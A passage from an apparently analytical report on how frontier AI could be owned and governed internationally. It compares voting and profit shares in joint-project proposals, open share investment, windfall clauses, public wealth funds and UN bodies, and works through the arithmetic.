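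Companies' shares cause a further problem because they carry no votes. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes, which is right if voteless shares count towards the total. If they do not count and companies buy the whole 23% of the equity, the United States has 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. It would also have 67.5% before the project sold any of the 23%, if unsold shares did not count.

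| Who holds the 23% | American share of votes | What the US still needs under the draft treaty | What it still needs under the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52% | 14.7 points | 14.7 points and five other founders |
| Companies, with their shares in the total | 52% | 14.7 points | 14.7 points and five other founders |
| Companies, with their shares left out | 67.5% | Nothing | Five other founders |

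The table assumes that countries in good standing can vote their 10%. If they cannot, and those shares don't count toward the total, the American share of the vote is even larger. The allies' control over major decisions therefore depends mostly on the founders' rule, and a final treaty would have to include it.

The technical safeguards distribute power differently from the votes. The United States could veto a model's release, but the other eight founders would have more than enough pieces of the files to decrypt the model without American help. If each founder could use the off switches alone, New Zealand could stop the project. Yet it might not have a seat on the board, because seats are for countries with more than 1% of the investment. If the eight divided their 15% according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2%.

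### What Nigeria would receive

Countries in good standing split half of their 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualify, the 10% is shared among countries with roughly 7.5 billion people, about 240 million of them in Nigeria.

- **Equal half:** 5% ÷ 184 = 0.027%
- **Population half:** 5% × 240 ÷ 7,500 = 0.160%
- **Nigeria's total:** 0.187%

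If the project distributed $1 trillion of profit in a year, Nigeria would get about $1.9 billion, or $7.80 per person. The United States would get $520 billion, or about $1,500 per person, more than 190 times Nigeria's amount per person. Today's gap in compute per person between the United States and India is about the same size.

The comparison is a little unfair to the plan, because the United States would have paid for its shares and Nigeria would get its for free. If the project earned only an ordinary return, only Nigeria would be receiving a gift. The gap matters most if AGI earns far more than it cost to build, which is also when people left out would have the strongest complaint.

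Dividing half of the 10% equally among countries also has odd results. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people, and its share of that half alone would come to about $27,000 per person. If the whole 10% were allocated by population, everyone outside the founding states would get about $13, and Nigeria's total would rise to $3.2 billion.

Nigeria would have almost no control over the project. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity. The author admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. This is reasonable if the United States would otherwise act alone. But Nigerians would have to rely on Germany or Canada, where they cannot vote, to object on their behalf.

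### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a stricter arrangement, under which only one institution in the world would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Any country could join. States would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and control sales of chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

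That limit is a thousandth of Forethought's. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or twenty times the limit. MAGIC would therefore have stopped everyone else from training models like GPT-4, which was already on sale. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit further as better algorithms got more out of each chip.

The laboratory would also work more slowly than Forethought's project. Its researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to prove them safe. They would slowly move on to more capable models if they succeeded, and stop and wait for a breakthrough if they didn't. *Taking control*, another 2023 plan that includes MAGIC, relies on a worldwide cap on compute to keep its researchers out of a race. It calls this democratic oversight.

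Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rule, so it is hard to know how democratic the oversight would be. They also give no formula for dividing the profits. They expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as medical discoveries, which cost little to share. Many states could join the moratorium, but only a few carefully vetted people could work on the most advanced research. Most member states would therefore have a claim to benefits but little say over how the laboratory worked.

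To prevent leaks, the laboratory would keep its machines off the internet, divide its scientists into separate groups, monitor their private lives and bar them from similar work after they left. One guarded site in a country like Singapore should be easier to protect than Forethought's data centres in several countries. But Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralising safety research could slow it, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A larger network would let researchers try more approaches but give thieves more places to break into.

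The MAGIC proposal leaves aside whether its moratorium is politically feasible, which is most of the problem. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the steps in a different order. States would first agree to halt frontier development, and a joint project would be one way to end the halt. The paper warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become more powerful than any of the states that created it. If ending the halt required a particular country to join, that country could prolong it by staying out.

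### "CERN for AI"

In July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The proposal still had few details by September, according to The Next Web (2024). People have since used the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different plans.

Some proposals call for a large competitor to American companies. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that general-purpose models have become too expensive for any single European organisation. The Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that such a project would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, at no more than five sites, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

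Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two European AI professors, want one pan-European research centre with independence and long-term public funding like CERN's. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports their warning that politicians may dilute or repackage the idea, since spreading computers around Europe would not create such a centre.

The CERN name fits Hoos and Irgens's centre better than it fits a project to build competitive products. CERN's members have little to fight over because it works openly and bans military work. A laboratory that hid its models from competitors or foreign armies would lose both advantages.

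*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that any CERN for AI would be just one more laboratory, and would stay two or three generations behind the leaders unless everyone else paused. It argues that governments would do better to create an inspectorate like the IAEA. The objection is strong if the purpose is to prevent dangerous AI, because an extra laboratory would not restrain the others, but it is weaker if European universities only want a good model that they can study from the inside.

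### An alliance run from Washington

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a joint project between the United States and China would be neither feasible nor desirable, because each could steal from the other. He proposes a partnership of the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies. Unlike Forethought, he includes Taiwan.

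His preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter plane. Lockheed Martin builds it for the United States, and allies contribute money at three levels. Their level affects how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get the planes. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

Belfield considers giving each state a veto, giving each state one vote, or weighting votes by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three because they could cause gridlock or let other states outvote it. The American government would probably make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. The allies' influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave. That freedom gives them the most leverage while the project still needs their money and equipment, and less once the chips are running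 in American data centres.

The allies would get more access to the partnership's models than control over them. They could use the models over the internet, or the partnership could send the model files to licensed companies and agencies in each country. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations.

He also partly answers the worry about bureaucracy. Governments would order chips in advance, build one cluster, train one model and then decide whether to pay for the next stage. They could repeat that decision every year or two instead of committing the full cost at the start. If the project went well, chip companies might sell their best chips to it first, or eventually only to the project. Private developers would then have to join or build smaller models, even if no law banned training large ones.

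Belfield considers leaks a serious risk. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union from inside the Manhattan Project, and a project with more countries has more people to vet. Belfield would keep the machines in the United States under American security. He notes that no AI company in 2024 reached even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, while protection against hostile states requires the fourth or fifth. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms, get permission to travel and, in some cases, prove where they were born. He expects these rules to slow research and drive some people away.

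Belfield compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven criteria. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

I find his case for peacefulness only partly convincing.

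A president would struggle to keep a surprise attack secret if several allies had to know about it, so a rival might fear one less. But China would still face a larger bloc with powerful AI, and could reasonably respond by speeding up its own work.

### A project without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together, without the two leading AI countries. The paper, whose 29 authors include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, argues that countries that import their AI can lose access to it, while those that refuse to import it may fall behind.

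The economic argument for a joint project is that, while running a model costs more as more people use it, training it costs the same whether it serves one country or ten. Ten countries that would each have trained a similar model can therefore save a great deal by training one together.

The partnership would have a few main sites. Members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and appointed managers would run it without seeking agreement on every decision. The founders would decide who could license the models and on what terms. The blueprint is much clearer about why states should pool their resources than about who would control the result, because it sets no voting shares.

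The blueprint counts 79,000 H100-equivalents of compute in the G7 countries other than the United States and 1,079,000 in the United States. The underlying data cover less than a tenth of the world's stock, so the ratio is more informative than the totals. The blueprint projects that five European "gigafactories" will add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but acknowledges that American companies sell much of this hardware.

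Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers on Google Scholar's list for machine learning, 87 reportedly come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for twenty years would count among the 87, and citation counts often favor older academic work. Many leading researchers therefore have ties to other countries, but the figure doesn't show how many would move.

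The cost estimates have aged worst:

| Blueprint's projection | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computer cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The blueprint extends past trends, multiplying the cost of a training run by 2.4 each year and the cost of a cluster by 1.9. It warns that this method is unreliable and that a laboratory may pay for several such projects in a year. According to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), by 2026 Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster. A year's rent would be $15 billion, more than twice the blueprint's estimate for buying the leading cluster. The European commitments it cites, worth just over €20 billion, are about 3% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026 alone.

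Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly less than Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. The largest item is $275–300 billion for 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. These would need 5–6 gigawatts of power. He adds $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for keeping the support of voters and industries, for example through subsidised electricity.

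Leicht calls these rough guesses, and some of the arithmetic is imprecise. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year, but four years of those salaries would come to at most $4.8 billion. His total could be far off and still be much larger than the blueprint's figures. Much of the difference arises because the blueprint covers one training run and one cluster, while Leicht includes failed experiments, further training and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work.

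Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership need not match American spending. They point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and think the project would leave its members with useful computers, data and expertise even if it fell short. Leicht thinks a laboratory that stays a few months behind is the wrong response to the danger, because importing the best American models is cheaper as long as the United States sells them, and if it stops, followers can no longer see what they are trying to copy.

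This seems too simple. A hospital cut off from the best American model would still prefer a slightly older one to none. But Leicht is right that governments should decide whether they want a frontier laboratory or a dependable supply of decent models, because their costs are so different.

A coalition would also have to withstand American pressure. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. The US could offer a member data centres or an exemption from export controls in return for leaving, so he wants members to commit most of their money irrevocably. The US could also stop Nvidia from selling to the project. The coalition might respond by threatening to withhold Dutch lithography machines, though Leicht considers this highly risky. If the project succeeded, it would add another competitor at the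 frontier and might speed up the AI race.

So far, middle powers have pooled much less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve meaningful technological choice, though none can match the two leaders alone. Canada joined Europe's shared supercomputing network in autumn 2026, and Canadian researchers and companies can now apply for time on JUPITER in Germany, according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany have also promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit laboratory.

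The Canadian government is putting a further C$1.6 billion into Cohere, a Toronto company that is merging with Germany's Aleph Alpha, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. That is about a quarter of one percent of Leicht's US-dollar estimate, and it buys Canada a stake in a company rather than a vote in a joint project.

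## Could shares, taxes and transfers spread ownership instead?

A country that cannot afford to build a frontier AI lab may still be able to buy shares in one. Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, foreigners have been able to buy its shares without a treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a broader version of this arrangement, in which companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world would buy their shares, and the home government would promise not to seize them.

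Bostrom compares this system with alternatives he considers realistic, above all a project owned by the US government, and doesn't claim that it is the fairest anyone could design. He intends it for the period before superintelligence. Much of its appeal is that the present system already resembles it.

### Separating votes from profits

The model works with one AGI company or several. In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells three classes of share. Every share earns the same profit, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A. The company might sell the other two only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and give some class C shares to its founders.

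Bostrom doesn't say how many shares of each class there would be. Suppose there were a billion in total:

| Class | Number of shares | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% | 31.1% |
| B | 99 million | 9.9% | 34.3% |
| C | 1 million | 0.1% | 34.6% |

Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of United States rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The limit would have to cover votes as well as shares, because in this illustration a country that bought every class C share would own a thousandth of the company but have more than a third of the votes.

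Anthropic's listing brought the world closer to this model on income than on control. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that TSMC was among the early backers of the share sale. But the founders' special share still carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

Foreign investors also need some assurance that the United States won't take the company once it becomes valuable. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell, and to put these promises into laws and treaties if possible. The company could keep some data centres and intellectual property abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys to its American data centres. If nine countries had keys and the machines needed signals from at least four to keep running, any six could shut them down by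 withholding theirs.

He also relies on self-interest, since powerful Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. Mining companies use the same tactic in unstable countries by bringing in prominent local families as investors.

Critics doubt that anyone should trust such promises from the US government, since one Congress can repeal what another enacted. Bostrom replies that foreigners still buy American government bonds at yields that are not especially high by historical standards, which is some evidence that they trust American financial commitments. But a government can pay its bondholders on time and still restrict a company it considers vital to national security.

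The promises would also not limit the government's regulatory powers. The United States could still stop the company from selling its best models abroad, as it briefly did with Fable 5. A foreign shareholder would then receive dividends from a model that nobody in their country could use.

### Is it less unequal than an American project?

Bostrom compares the two arrangements using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, imagine lining up the world's population from poorest to richest and plotting the share of the total that the poorest 10% own, then the poorest 20%, and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal line, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is:

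*G* = 1 − 2*B*

For the American project, Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. The curve therefore stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

*G* = 1 − (2 × 0.021) = 0.958, or about 0.96

For open investment, he assumes that people would own AI companies in the same proportions as they own shares in general. He starts from a 2022 estimate of 0.889 for world wealth and raises it to 0.90–0.92 because share ownership is more concentrated than wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of public shares. He concludes that open investment is less unequal than an American project.

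The first problem is that 0.90–0.92 is a guess, and many people who own a little land or a house own no shares. If a fraction *q* of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, the figure for the whole world is 1 − *q*(1 − *g*). If 20% of people own shares, directly or through a pension, the world figure is 0.92 when *g* is 0.6 and 0.96 when *g* is 0.8. At 0.96, Bostrom's advantage disappears.

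The Gini coefficient is also a poor measure of concentration at the very top. Under his assumptions about the American project, the 1% of humanity with the largest stakes would own about 24% of it, because Americans are about 4.2% of humanity and 1 is 24% of 4.2. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably more than half of its shares. Open investment therefore looks *more* unequal than the American project when measured by the top 1%'s share.

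Bostrom also applies his comparison to influence, where it is even weaker than for money. Suppose seven founders have 50.1% of a company's votes and the other votes are distributed like world share ownership, which has a Gini coefficient of 0.91. The coefficient for all votes is then 1 − (0.499 × 0.09), or 0.955, almost the same as for the American project.

However, the comparison is generous to the American project because it assumes that every citizen would have an equal stake and equal influence, which a government would be unlikely to give them. Bostrom notes that Harry Truman was vice-president during the Manhattan Project but didn't know it existed until he became president. Most of humanity would get very little from either arrangement, and the figures aren't enough to determine which is fairer.

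### Adding an equal payment

A transfer can change the result more than the choice of owner. Suppose a fraction *a* of the income goes equally to everyone in the world, and the rest still follows share ownership. The new curve is a weighted average of the diagonal, which has an area of ½ under it, and the old curve. The area under it is therefore *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)*B*, and the new coefficient is:

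1 − *a* − 2(1 − *a*)*B* = (1 − *a*)(1 − 2*B*) = (1 − *a*)*G*

Paying out 10% equally cuts the Gini coefficient by 10%. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) calculates that $1 trillion divided among everyone alive comes to almost $122 each.

| Paid equally to everyone | Open investment (*G* = 0.91) | American project (*G* = 0.958) | Each person's payment from $1 trillion of income |
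|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.91 | 0.96 | $0 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.91 | $6 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.86 | $12 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.77 | $24 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.48 | $61 |

An American project that paid 5% of its income equally to everyone on Earth would score 0.91, the same as open investment without that payment. Bostrom expects taxes to make open investment more equal than it is in his basic figures, because governments in many countries would tax profits or dividends and spend the money on their citizens. But he also says the tax on a company's profits goes mainly to its home country, so much of the benefit would stay in the United States.

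### Who could buy in?

The most obvious objection is that poor people can't afford shares. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that $18 is about 17% of Ethiopia's monthly economic output per person. One Anthropic share, at $97.17 on the evening of its first day of trading, would therefore cost nearly a month's output per person.

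Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would probably have even less in an American government project or a privately held company. He suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf. This helps only if those organisations have the money, and the countries with the poorest citizens tend to have the least to invest.

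Shareholders also differ from citizens in having one vote per share rather than one per person. Many savers don't vote, because they own shares through a fund whose managers vote for them. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this delegation to representative democracy, but savers with more invested delegate more votes, whereas rich and poor citizens delegate equally.

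A third objection is that the model would make founders and early investors immensely rich for taking risks with other people's lives. Someone who accepts the earlier argument about imposed risk might think these people should pay compensation instead. Bostrom replies that society should be slow to confiscate money that people invested under the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, provided rates did not approach 100%.

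His reply is stronger against seizing past gains than against taxing future ones. If Congress announced a tax now, investors would have time to decide whether the risk was still worth taking. The $1 trillion threshold also seems far too high to address the complaint, since a founder could make $900 billion in a year without paying the extra tax.

### The price of a tenth

Marketplace reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of trading on 19 November 2026. A 10% stake at that price would cost:

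10% × $1.75 trillion = $175 billion

That is about $22 for every person outside the United States, and about a third of Leicht's rough estimate of the cost of four years of an independent laboratory run by middle powers.

Anthropic's valuation includes shares that it has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, the company was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price with these shares and about $1.1 trillion without them. A buyer could get 10% of the existing shares for around $128 billion, but this stake would shrink to about 7% of the company once the promised shares were issued.

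Finding enough shares would be difficult too. Anthropic's public offering and a private sale to other companies raised $107.3 billion, or about 7% of its value. A buyer who had taken every share in both would still have held less than a tenth of the company, and trying to buy enough on the market to reach a tenth would push up the price.

The stake would earn very little at first. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If the company earned the same in the second half and paid the whole year's income to shareholders, the owner of a tenth would receive $320 million, a return of less than 0.2%, so the buyer would be betting on much larger profits later.

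### If the government takes the company

*Expropriation* is when a government takes private property. Under the US Constitution, the federal government must pay "just compensation" when it takes property for public use, and courts usually set this at the market value on the date of the taking. This protection also covers foreign owners of property in the United States. Many investment treaties require similar compensation and let foreign investors take disputes to international arbitrators.

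Compensation only partly protects an investor in AGI if a government takes over the company. Suppose a foreign fund owns a tenth of a company worth $1.75 trillion, and the government takes the company at that price. The fund receives $175 billion. If the company then develops AGI and its value reaches $10 trillion, the fund's stake would have been worth $1 trillion, $825 billion more than it received. The original price would have reflected the chance of AGI, but only as investors judged it at the time.

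The fund would also lose its votes, and money can't replace them if the fund bought the stake to influence how the company used AGI.

The duty to compensate makes outright seizure expensive, but a government can often weaken an owner's position more cheaply through regulation or taxation, for which it usually owes no compensation. Bostrom notes that the US government can already force defence contractors to give its orders priority, and can limit foreign investors' ownership, voting rights and access to information. Foreign owners of an AGI company probably have more to fear from these powers than from formal nationalisation, which is why he wants promises that go beyond existing property law.

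### Promising to give away a windfall

Companies could also promise part of their future profits to people who own no shares. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies make a binding commitment before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits. What a company owed would depend on its annual profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

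| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Amount the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume gross world product is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The company would owe:

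- nothing on the first $0.268 trillion;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of its profits. That would be about $60 for each person alive today.

Smaller windfalls would yield very little. With gross world product at roughly its present level of $120 trillion, a company with $1 trillion in profits would owe $8.8 billion, or about a dollar per person. Forethought's project would give countries in good standing $100 billion of the same profits.

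The brackets also collect less when profits are spread across several companies. If four companies each made $1.25 trillion in the 2060 example, none would reach the 20% bracket, and together they would owe about $39 billion on combined profits of $5 trillion. A company might therefore try to split itself up. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about evasion through accounting and contracts, and say that careful drafting could prevent some of it.

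They expect companies to consider signing because the promise costs little while a windfall remains unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of the profits in their example, they estimate the cost at about $650 million in present value, though discounting their figures back to 2019 gives closer to $1 billion. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away $447 million in cash. The promise becomes more expensive as the windfall becomes more likely, so a company already close to AGI has less reason to sign.

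O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But a willing company can adopt the clause without the political majority that a tax needs, and money from the clause could more easily go abroad. OpenAI once had a similar rule, under which returns above a high limit went to its non-profit parent. Dennis and colleagues write that by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon the limit to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold.

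### Sharing money, models or the means to build them

Dennis and colleagues, in their report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), divide international benefit sharing into three types. Each gives the recipient something different:

| What is shared | Examples | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for developing AI | Chips, data, training for engineers | Build or adapt its own models |
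| Access to AI systems | Cheaper subscriptions, freely available models | Use models that others have built |
| Financial proceeds | Cash payments, dividends, a global fund | Spend the money on anything |

None of the three gives the recipient a vote in a leading laboratory. A country that received chips could control the models it built with them, but it would also need engineers, data and electricity. Access can be expensive. In early 2025, a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Access is also of little use without an internet connection, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

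Money is the most flexible thing to share because a government or family can spend it on medicine instead of AI, but it is hard to persuade countries to send it. The UN asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded that in 2023. If AI profits raised American national income by $1 trillion, giving 0.7% of that increase would add $7 billion of aid, or less than a dollar for each person outside the United States.

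One alternative is an "AI Growth Bond", in which a group of governments would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. These payments would tend to rise as AI companies prospered, which might also be when workers were losing their jobs to AI. The governments would still have to find the money for the shares, and a tenth of Anthropic alone would cost $175 billion. A global fund financed by donations, such as the UN's proposed fund for AI capacity, would be easier to start, but it would depend on donors continuing to pay.

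Dennis and colleagues warn that any of these schemes might be unnecessary if AI becomes cheap and spreads through ordinary trade. Sharing chips or powerful models could also help people misuse them. And donors could use any of the schemes to pressure recipients into adopting policies they would otherwise reject.

### Public wealth funds

The largest proposals for public ownership now come from American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI's wealth must benefit humanity because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. He introduced a bill in June 2026 under which a public fund would take 50% of the voting shares of the largest American AI companies. Tom's Hardware reports that his office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American $1,000 a year.

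The fund would share control as well as income, because its votes and board seats would let the government block company decisions it considered harmful. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) supports both aims but favours a different way to achieve them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly suggested that the leading American AI labs each give the government a 5% stake. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* says this would not come close to giving the government control. A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $88 billion. OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, according to the newsletter *Wind of change*. Companies would voluntarily donate shares to the fund, which would pay dividends to American citizens.

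In August 2025, the US government agreed to convert $8.9 billion in grants it had promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%, with no votes or board seats. Scott Stanford, in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies’ Riches*, objects that proposals for government stakes leave the shares with the government, whereas he wants the public to receive a dividend.

| Proposal | What it would share | Does it include foreigners? |
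|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's open investment | Profits and some votes | Yes, if they can afford shares |
| Windfall Clause | Part of very large profits | Yes, in principle |
| Global fund or AI Growth Bond | Grants or dividends | Yes |
| Sanders's fund | Half the voting shares, and dividends | No |
| OpenAI's fund | Dividends from donated shares | No |
| Altman's 5% stakes | Shares for the US government | No |
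| The Intel stake | Shares without votes | No |

Sanders bases his argument on what humanity contributed, but his dividend would go only to Americans. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year. If the fund divided the same money among everyone in the world, each person would get about $41. A senator has obvious political reasons to prefer paying only Americans, but those reasons don't follow from his argument about humanity's knowledge.

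Foreigners could even be worse off. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* describes Sanders's plan as a one-time 50% levy that companies would pay in shares. Courts might have to decide whether this was a tax or an expropriation that required compensation. If they allowed it without compensation, a Norwegian pension fund with shares in one of the companies would lose part of its investment to finance a dividend that Norwegians could not collect.

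## What have the UN and groups of states set up so far?

No international organisation owns a frontier AI model or a stake in a company that builds one. Since 2024 governments have created a UN scientific panel and a UN meeting on AI, and 38 of them have signed a Chinese-led treaty to set up an organisation in Shanghai. They have also issued several declarations. European countries jointly pay for supercomputers and divide the time on them, but these machines make up a tiny part of the world's compute.

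### The advisory body's report

In 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked a group of 39 experts how the world should govern AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), sampled seven international initiatives and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them. *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists the seven: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, the G7's code of conduct, the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights.

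The 118 countries outside all seven initiatives make up about three-fifths of the UN's members. They mainly missed the chance to influence the agenda. Joining all seven would not have given a country any chips or votes in any company. Only the Council of Europe's treaty is legally binding, and it covers how its parties use AI, not who owns it. UNCTAD warns that, without the excluded countries' influence, international rules may neglect problems such as the damage from mining metals for AI hardware and the poor conditions of people who prepare data for AI.

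The experts recommended seven things:

1. a scientific panel on AI;
2. a policy dialogue between governments, twice a year;
3. an exchange for technical standards;
4. a network of centres to train people and build skills;
5. a global fund to help poorer countries get compute, data and expertise;
6. a common framework for the data used to train AI;
7. a small AI office in the UN secretariat.

The network and the fund would give countries some access, but none of the seven would give them control over a frontier company or a share of its profits.

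The experts also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one yet. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. One reason to wait is that an agency designed around the models of 2024 might have had the wrong powers by 2026. But the seabed talks suggest that a capable state becomes harder to bind once it expects to gain a lot by acting alone. If one country pulls far ahead in AI, it will probably have the least interest in an agency at the time when all the others want one.

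### A panel and a dialogue

Governments accepted the first two recommendations quickly. In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement that committed governments to a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The Assembly created both by resolution in August 2025. The resolution gives them a secure place in the UN system but no authority over companies or governments.

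The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms and don't represent their governments. It summarises the evidence once a year but isn't allowed to tell governments which policies to adopt. It can't make a laboratory hand over a model or its test results, so it depends on what companies and outside researchers publish or volunteer.

On 22 November 2026 the panel released a brief on building AI capacity that encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Vukosi Marivate, a panel member from the University of Pretoria, said that more than 1,000 languages already have the basis they need to catch up, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

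This finding affects how useful a right to AI access is. Suppose a nurse in Haiti and a nurse in Ohio both get free subscriptions to the same model. If it makes more dangerous mistakes in Haitian Creole than in English, the nurse in Haiti gets worse service despite having the same right. A treaty that guarantees access might therefore also need to include funding for testing and data in smaller languages.

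The other new body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member. It held its first full session over two days in Geneva in July 2026. Its proposed themes include access to AI applications, skills in high-performance computing and open AI models, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In September, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the session, published an 18-page, non-binding summary of where they think governments agree.

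Guterres says that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because every UN member could take part in the Assembly's work on the Compact, but he may have meant specialised forums such as the G7 and the AI summits. The figure still suggests that the Dialogue reached many of the countries the advisory body had counted as left out.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue gets its legitimacy from including everyone, but that this also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Protecting children from AI was a recurring theme, and governments can agree on that without deciding who should own data centres. The next session is in New York on 3–4 May 2027, when new chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings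 on the priorities for governing AI.

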